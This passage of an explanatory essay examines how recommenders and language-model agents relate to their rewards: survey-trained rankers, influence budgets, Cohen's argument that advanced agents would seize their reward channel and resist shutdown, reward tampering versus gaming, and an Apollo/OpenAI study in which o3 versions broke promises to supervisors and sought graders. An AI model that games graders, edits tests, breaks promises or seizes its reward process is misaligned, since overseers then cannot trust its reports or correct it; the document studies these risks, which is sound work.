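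Some platforms now ask users directly about their satisfaction, though mostly with the current video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that trains its live ranking model on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can reply "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap. The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

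The system gets less than one answer per 10,000 views, because the question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those produce a reply. If the ranking model simply trained on these answers along with all its other data, clicks and viewing time would outweigh them.

Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate part of the network on the survey answers, with parameters that behavioural data can't overwrite. This part learns to predict which of two videos a person would find more satisfying. An extra training term pushes the main model to rank that video higher, and pushes harder when the main model favours it less than the survey part does. Both parts update continuously.

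In a seven-day test on two parts of the platform, the proportion of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Time on the app also rose by 0.40% and 0.34%. Kuaishou has since put the system into production. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) added a correction for bias in the satisfaction data to this model and, in another seven-day test, reported further small gains in retention, viewing time and interactions such as likes and comments.

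Meta has made a similar change to Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. It asks randomly selected viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model trained on the answers helps rank videos for everyone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the change led Reels to show more niche, high-quality videos and increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

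These results suggest that surveys contain useful information that clicks don't. They are weaker evidence about whether a platform would put satisfaction ahead of viewing time, because both rose in every test. A test where people would be happier watching less would be more informative. The Kuaishou survey also excludes videos that people skip within a few seconds, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Li and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour and found that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey would be unnecessary if its answers always matched behaviour.

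Survey rewards also don't remove the incentive to change people. A converted Bob would say he was satisfied with each conspiracy video. In terms of the eight objectives, these surveys still use the judgement of the current self and only measure it better. A long-horizon learner trained on them could earn more reward by making people easier to satisfy. Kuaishou's system avoids most of this problem because its survey reward covers one video at a time, not because it asks users instead of watching their behaviour. Thumbs ratings are also direct judgements, and OpenAI believes they helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

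Asking people what they want to see in future might give their earlier preferences more weight. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* tested one way to ask. Participants had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, so the researchers could see what they engaged with. They also divided a fixed number of coins among the posts to show what they wanted more of in their feeds. The researchers looked for people who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. A platform could record such choices when someone joins and compare them with the feed a year later, but it would have to decide whether the person had simply changed their mind.

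Week-long tests can't show whether survey-trained feeds change people less. Late-night use stayed higher for at least eight weeks after the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a platform that surveys its news readers on a repeating schedule. The paper found almost no published work on how people's experience of recommenders changes over time, so the platform's survey team had little guidance on how long a change takes to have an effect or how long the effect lasts.

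### A budget for influence

Another approach is to allow influence but limit the amount. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a limit as one of five constraints on AI systems that interact with people over long periods. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy:

Δ(t) = distance between the two sets of expected preferences at time t

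The system may use only policies for which the total ΣΔ(t) stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a cap. Suppose we measure interest in politics by how often someone picks a political story from a fixed test page. Under the reference policy, the figure would stay at 30%. Under a new feed, it rises to 32%, 36%, 42% and 50% over four weeks. The gaps Δ(t) are 2, 6, 12 and 20 points, or 40 in total. With a budget of 50 and a cap of 15, the feed stays within budget but exceeds the cap in week four, so the system may not use it.

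Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but their formula limits how far people can be from the reference at any time. It would allow a jump of 14 points in a week but forbid a drift of 16 points over ten years. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step, so a permanent shift of five points would use up a budget of 50 in ten weeks. B would therefore have to grow with the period it covers. If the average is taken over many users, a feed that pushed half of them left and half right by the same amount would use none of the budget.

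Most of these faults look fixable, for instance by capping the change in the gap and measuring it for each person. Choosing the reference is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for an educational one. They acknowledge that a no-intervention reference fails where existing preferences do harm, as in addiction, because helping someone quit would count against the budget. They report no experiments, but their suggestion to compare people's choices in a fixed setting is practical and resembles Google's post-period, when everyone saw the same adverts.

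Another of their constraints requires that people endorse the outcome afterwards. On its own, this constraint would have the same flaw as the final-reward objective, because the converted Bob endorses his conversion. A limit on influence would help by making it harder for a system to manufacture that endorsement.

A designer can also restrict a system's goals. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study bandits that show menus to people whose tastes depend on their past choices. One of their algorithms competes only with mixes of choices that it could produce by selecting menus, whatever the person's current tastes. Another can compete with nearly any mix, but it assumes that people grow fonder of what they choose and remember recent choices best. The narrower goal reduces the incentive to change people's tastes, since the system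 can reach it by changing the menu.

Users can also limit a recommender's influence by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who do this once their opinions have moved too far. Opinions run from −1 to 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their current one (or their friends') and the recommendation. Without a click, the recommendation is left out of the average.

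Suppose the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone without friends in the model starts with an opinion of 0 while the feed always recommends 1. Their first click moves their opinion to 0.20, and their second moves it to 0.26. If their tolerance is 0.25, they halve their chance of clicking next time. If they then skip a recommendation, their opinion falls back to about 0.10.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the person's own, the chance of a click eventually falls to zero. The feed then influences the person only through friends. This protects people mainly because they stop using the feed, and it depends on the model's assumption that opinions return after being shifted. It also requires people to notice that they have changed, and most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment didn't even notice a change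 in their feed.

Such users would still give a long-horizon recommender an incentive not to push them past their tolerance, because doing so would reduce future clicks. A myopic recommender would lack this incentive because its objective does not include future clicks.

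## Would these systems act to secure their own reward?

Most of the systems described so far can raise their reward only by changing how their users react. A more capable system might instead take control of the machinery that records those reactions and turns them into reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent that keeps receiving reward would probably do this if certain premises hold. Most of those premises don't hold for today's recommenders, but a language model agent that trains on live feedback comes closer to meeting them.

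### The argument and its premises

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world. But the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: reward is the number on the box, or reward is the number the camera sees.

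The agent can test what determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent can then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from interfering. People would switch it off if they noticed, so a limited attempt would fail. Cohen expects the agent to keep gathering resources even when its reward is almost secure, since raising the probability of permanent maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is still a gain. In The Decoder, the three researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

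The argument has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay a small cost now for information that helps later.
3. It does not start out treating the camera explanation as far less plausible than the box explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little compared with the reward at stake.
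5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would give it control of its reward.
6. It can beat the people who try to stop it.

Labelling some rewards as mistakes might not help. If the designers pressed a button whenever the paper was in the way, the agent could conclude that reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button.

Cohen does not think the premises hold for every agent. A chess program violates the third premise, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that someone could tamper with. A very myopic agent violates the fourth, because an experiment would take up much of the short period over which it counts reward. Cohen has also deliberately designed an agent to violate the second. He doubts the argument works for moderately advanced agents, since any suspicious act short of taking full control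 would get them shut down.

### How three live systems compare

On a news page, a reader reacts to a story and clicks, the site logs the click, and the training program turns the log entry into a numerical reward. An agent could intervene at any of these steps if it had suitable actions and something to gain. The table shows whether these conditions hold for LinUCB, YouTube's long-horizon ranker and Composer as Cursor was training it in March 2026.

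| Condition | LinUCB on a news page | YouTube's long-horizon ranker | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues after release | Yes | Yes, through periodic retraining | Yes, with new versions as often as every five hours |
| Actions can affect the source of reward | Only through readers | Only through viewers | Through programmers, and through outputs that the scoring handles badly |
| Plans over future reward | No | Training counts later visits | Limited; rewards mostly reflect reactions within about an hour |
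| Models how reward is produced | No; it estimates click rates | It estimates later engagement, not how the platform records it | Possible, but untested in Cursor's published accounts |
| Wide range of actions | No; it picks an article | No; it picks and orders videos | Yes; it writes code and runs commands |

LinUCB gives up some expected clicks to gain information when it shows the neglected cookery story, as the second premise requires. But it can only test hypotheses about how often people click each article. It cannot represent the possibility that reward comes from a log entry rather than a reader, and none of its actions would forge an entry.

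A long-horizon recommender can learn that some sequences of recommendations bring more clicks later without modeling why. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a typical design in which the recommender represents its situation as click counts for several categories of content over several recent periods. With 20 categories and five periods, that is 100 numbers. A large neural network may infer more about a person than these counts directly record, but the counts contain no information about servers, logs or the program that calculates reward.

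Frequent retraining does not lengthen a system's horizon, the period over which it counts reward. Cohen distinguishes this horizon from the history an agent can learn from. A bandit could train on ten years of clicks and still gain nothing, under its objective, from securing tomorrow's clicks.

Composer has far more ways to act, though its two known hacks, the broken tool calls and the needless questions, required no understanding of the scoring. Training only had to make whatever escaped a penalty more common. Composer's short horizon offers some protection, but Cohen points out that an agent that counts only the next hour's reward might still gain by spending an hour and a half disabling the clock that ends the hour. The protection then depends on how long it takes to break the clock, not how long it takes to seize control of everything else.

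There is better evidence that other language models represent the process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. Versions of OpenAI's o3 searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of samples on some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. These models faced automated graders rather than live users, but the cases make the first premise much more plausible for a language model agent than for a bandit.

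### Is changing a user reward tampering?

Whether a recommender can intervene in its reward depends on what counts as part of the reward process. If the process includes the user, a feed that makes its readers angrier to get more replies is intervening. The recommender has no action that can alter the process if it starts only at the log.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. In gaming, by contrast, an agent exploits a badly designed reward without changing how it works. Composer's hacks look like gaming, but the paper allows that social media may already involve tampering. It cites the hypothesis that algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes, and says this would be tampering if the hypothesis were true and the intended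 task were to serve useful content. It also says tampering is easiest to see in online learning, because the agent acts in the same world where its reward is computed.

The main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct the program by visiting the user, and it can change the rewards directly by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent makes both objects earn reward and pushes both into the goal area.

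One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it has no reason to seek one that gives higher rewards. This works only if the agent also ignores how a changed reward function would alter its own later choices. Otherwise it avoids the user, whose correction would stop it from collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected the program.

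Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that the user is part of the environment, not a reward function. A recommender's reward function is a fixed formula that turns clicks into numbers, and recommendations don't change it. Changing the user changes the chance of the next click. Reinforcement learning describes this with a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering a form of "transition tampering".

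They argue that three of the remedies in Everitt and colleagues' paper do not carry over to recommenders. One has the agent learn the intended reward from the user's feedback, another uses the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a safe policy, and the third is the version that avoids the user in the grid. All three assume that the hidden quantity behind the intended reward does not affect what happens next. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's preferences, which determine the next click. Designers could restore the assumption by leaving clicks out of the recommender's inputs, but then it would have nothing to learn from.

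This means the proofs that those remedies work no longer apply, but some adaptations may still work. Farquhar and colleagues tested a method much like the safe-policy remedy. They scored each recommender by the interests users would have had without it, which slowed the drift on a simulated news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think the remaining remedy could be adapted so that the recommender has an explicit model of the user's tastes and scores its plans by the clicks that model predicts. In the earlier calculation, showing a strong-left reader seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones earned 17.95 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing posts alone. Scored by the reader's present tastes (a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing post and 40% for a left-wing one), the same session gets only 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9. This is less than 12, so the recommender would no longer gain by polarizing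 the reader.

The difficulty is keeping the model up to date. If the reader becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, a system that relies on an old model will keep withholding political stories. Refitting the model after each visit would solve this, and it need not restore the incentive to influence the reader as long as the system evaluates each plan with the current model. But if the company then kept whichever version of the system earned the most actual clicks, it would again be selecting for any influence on readers that increased clicks.

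The label matters mainly for choosing a defence. Locking down the log and the reward code would protect against an agent that might alter them, but it would not help a reader whom the feed was polarizing. Everitt and colleagues say that the usual mathematical description of a learner and its environment is not enough to determine whether something is reward-function tampering. That also depends on which part of the environment the designers treat as the reward function and what they assumed the agent would leave alone.

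Kasirzadeh and Evans's reply works well for a recommender that gets one point per click, but less well for Kuaishou's OneRec and Meta's chatbot, which took rewards from models trained on users' reactions. If such a system changed its users, and the company retrained the reward model on their new reactions, the reward function would change too. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of influence on a reward function's training *feedback tampering*. The same change in a person could therefore be transition tampering in one product and reward tampering in another.

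### Does reward become the goal?

The argument so far assumes that an advanced agent tries to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that training need not produce such an agent. Reward determines which behaviours training strengthens, but the resulting agent may pursue some other goal, or none. In one experiment, an agent meant to collect a coin in a game learned to run to the right instead.

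In the REINFORCE rule behind YouTube's candidate generator, the reward R sets the size of each change to the parameters. Under this simple rule, if the click log broke and every R became 0, the updates would also be zero and the model would go on choosing videos exactly as before. Nothing in the rule would make the model try to repair the log. Past clicks may be among the model's inputs, but only as information about the viewer.

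Hear This Idea's interviewer put to Cohen the objection that continued reward will keep changing a system without giving it an interest in receiving more reward. The interviewer compared this to dog breeding, where a breeder who always picks the best of ten puppies will make later generations good at the task, though no dog ever learns that anyone is selecting them.

Cohen replied that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to work out what counts as success as it goes. If it plays a series of new video games, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for, and it can then interfere with that observation. He also doubts that any system could get far more reward than a person without in some sense trying to. People seem to be a counterexample, since evolution selected us for reproduction but few of us consciously pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is a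 slow, crude optimizer that had no chance to prepare us for sperm banks, whereas a training program could simulate such novelties in advance.

He accepts that a system might do a narrow task well without this kind of reasoning. Ranking a feed seems to be such a task. A click is worth the same on every visit, so the recommender never has to learn what counts as success.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

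It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is pursuing reward. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to do what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents said that the automatic grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a copy could not simply imitate them. The measure is

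gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences must conflict, since a model told only that its grader likes double quotes might use them because it infers that users like them too.

The researchers applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

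They then tried a choice with more at stake. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

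In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any documents, so the largest change came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty in that condition seems to have depended on what it thought would score well. A second test, about falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

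Training that encourages cheating had a related effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to edit the tests in coding tasks. On one of the style choices, the retrained model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results count against a strong form of Turner's objection, that reward only shapes a model's habits and the model never takes reward into account. They are consistent with his milder point, which Højmark and colleagues accept, that a model can earn high reward without any concept of it. Only the o3 run provides evidence that a model sides with the grader more as training continues. Most of the tests were short coding tasks, and the method sometimes fails because a model doesn't recall the documents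 while it works.

The study did not test whether a model would secure its future reward, for example by protecting the grader or making sure that it keeps giving high scores. A model could break a promise in order to satisfy a grader on its current task and be indifferent to whether anyone scores it later. The test answers also earned no reward. The tendency to satisfy graders came from earlier training, so a model can keep it after its developers stop updating it.

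### What carries over to recommenders

Højmark and colleagues expect training to favour attention to the grader because this general strategy scores well across many environments. A language model is trained on thousands of tasks with different rules for success. Its training text also covers graders, tests and AI companies, so it has the concepts to work out what each grader rewards. A feed's ranker usually has one kind of task and one reward formula. It would gain little from modelling the grader instead of predicting clicks directly, and it has no training text that could teach it that a grader exists.

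Changing the formula does not necessarily change the model's task. When X's staff changed the weight on "not interested", the model's task was still to predict each reaction.

The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary recommenders, and it provides no evidence about whether they steer their users, which they could do without a concept of reward. It is more relevant to a coding agent like Composer, which went through extensive reinforcement learning on simulated tasks before its live training. However, Højmark and colleagues used documents that put pleasing the grader in conflict with pleasing the user, and live feedback narrows that conflict because Cursor computed its reward from users' reactions. The two would conflict mainly where the scoring was faulty, as with the discarded tool calls, or where users approved of something that was bad for them.

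Cursor could adapt the test to find out whether live training adds to the tendency. It would train two copies of the same version of the agent for equally long, one on live feedback and the other on simulated tasks, and then give each the contrasting documents. A larger gap in the first copy would suggest that users' feedback had made the agent more attentive to its scoring. Cursor would also have to give the agent a harmless imitation of the scoring system that it could alter, to learn whether it would act to secure its own reward.
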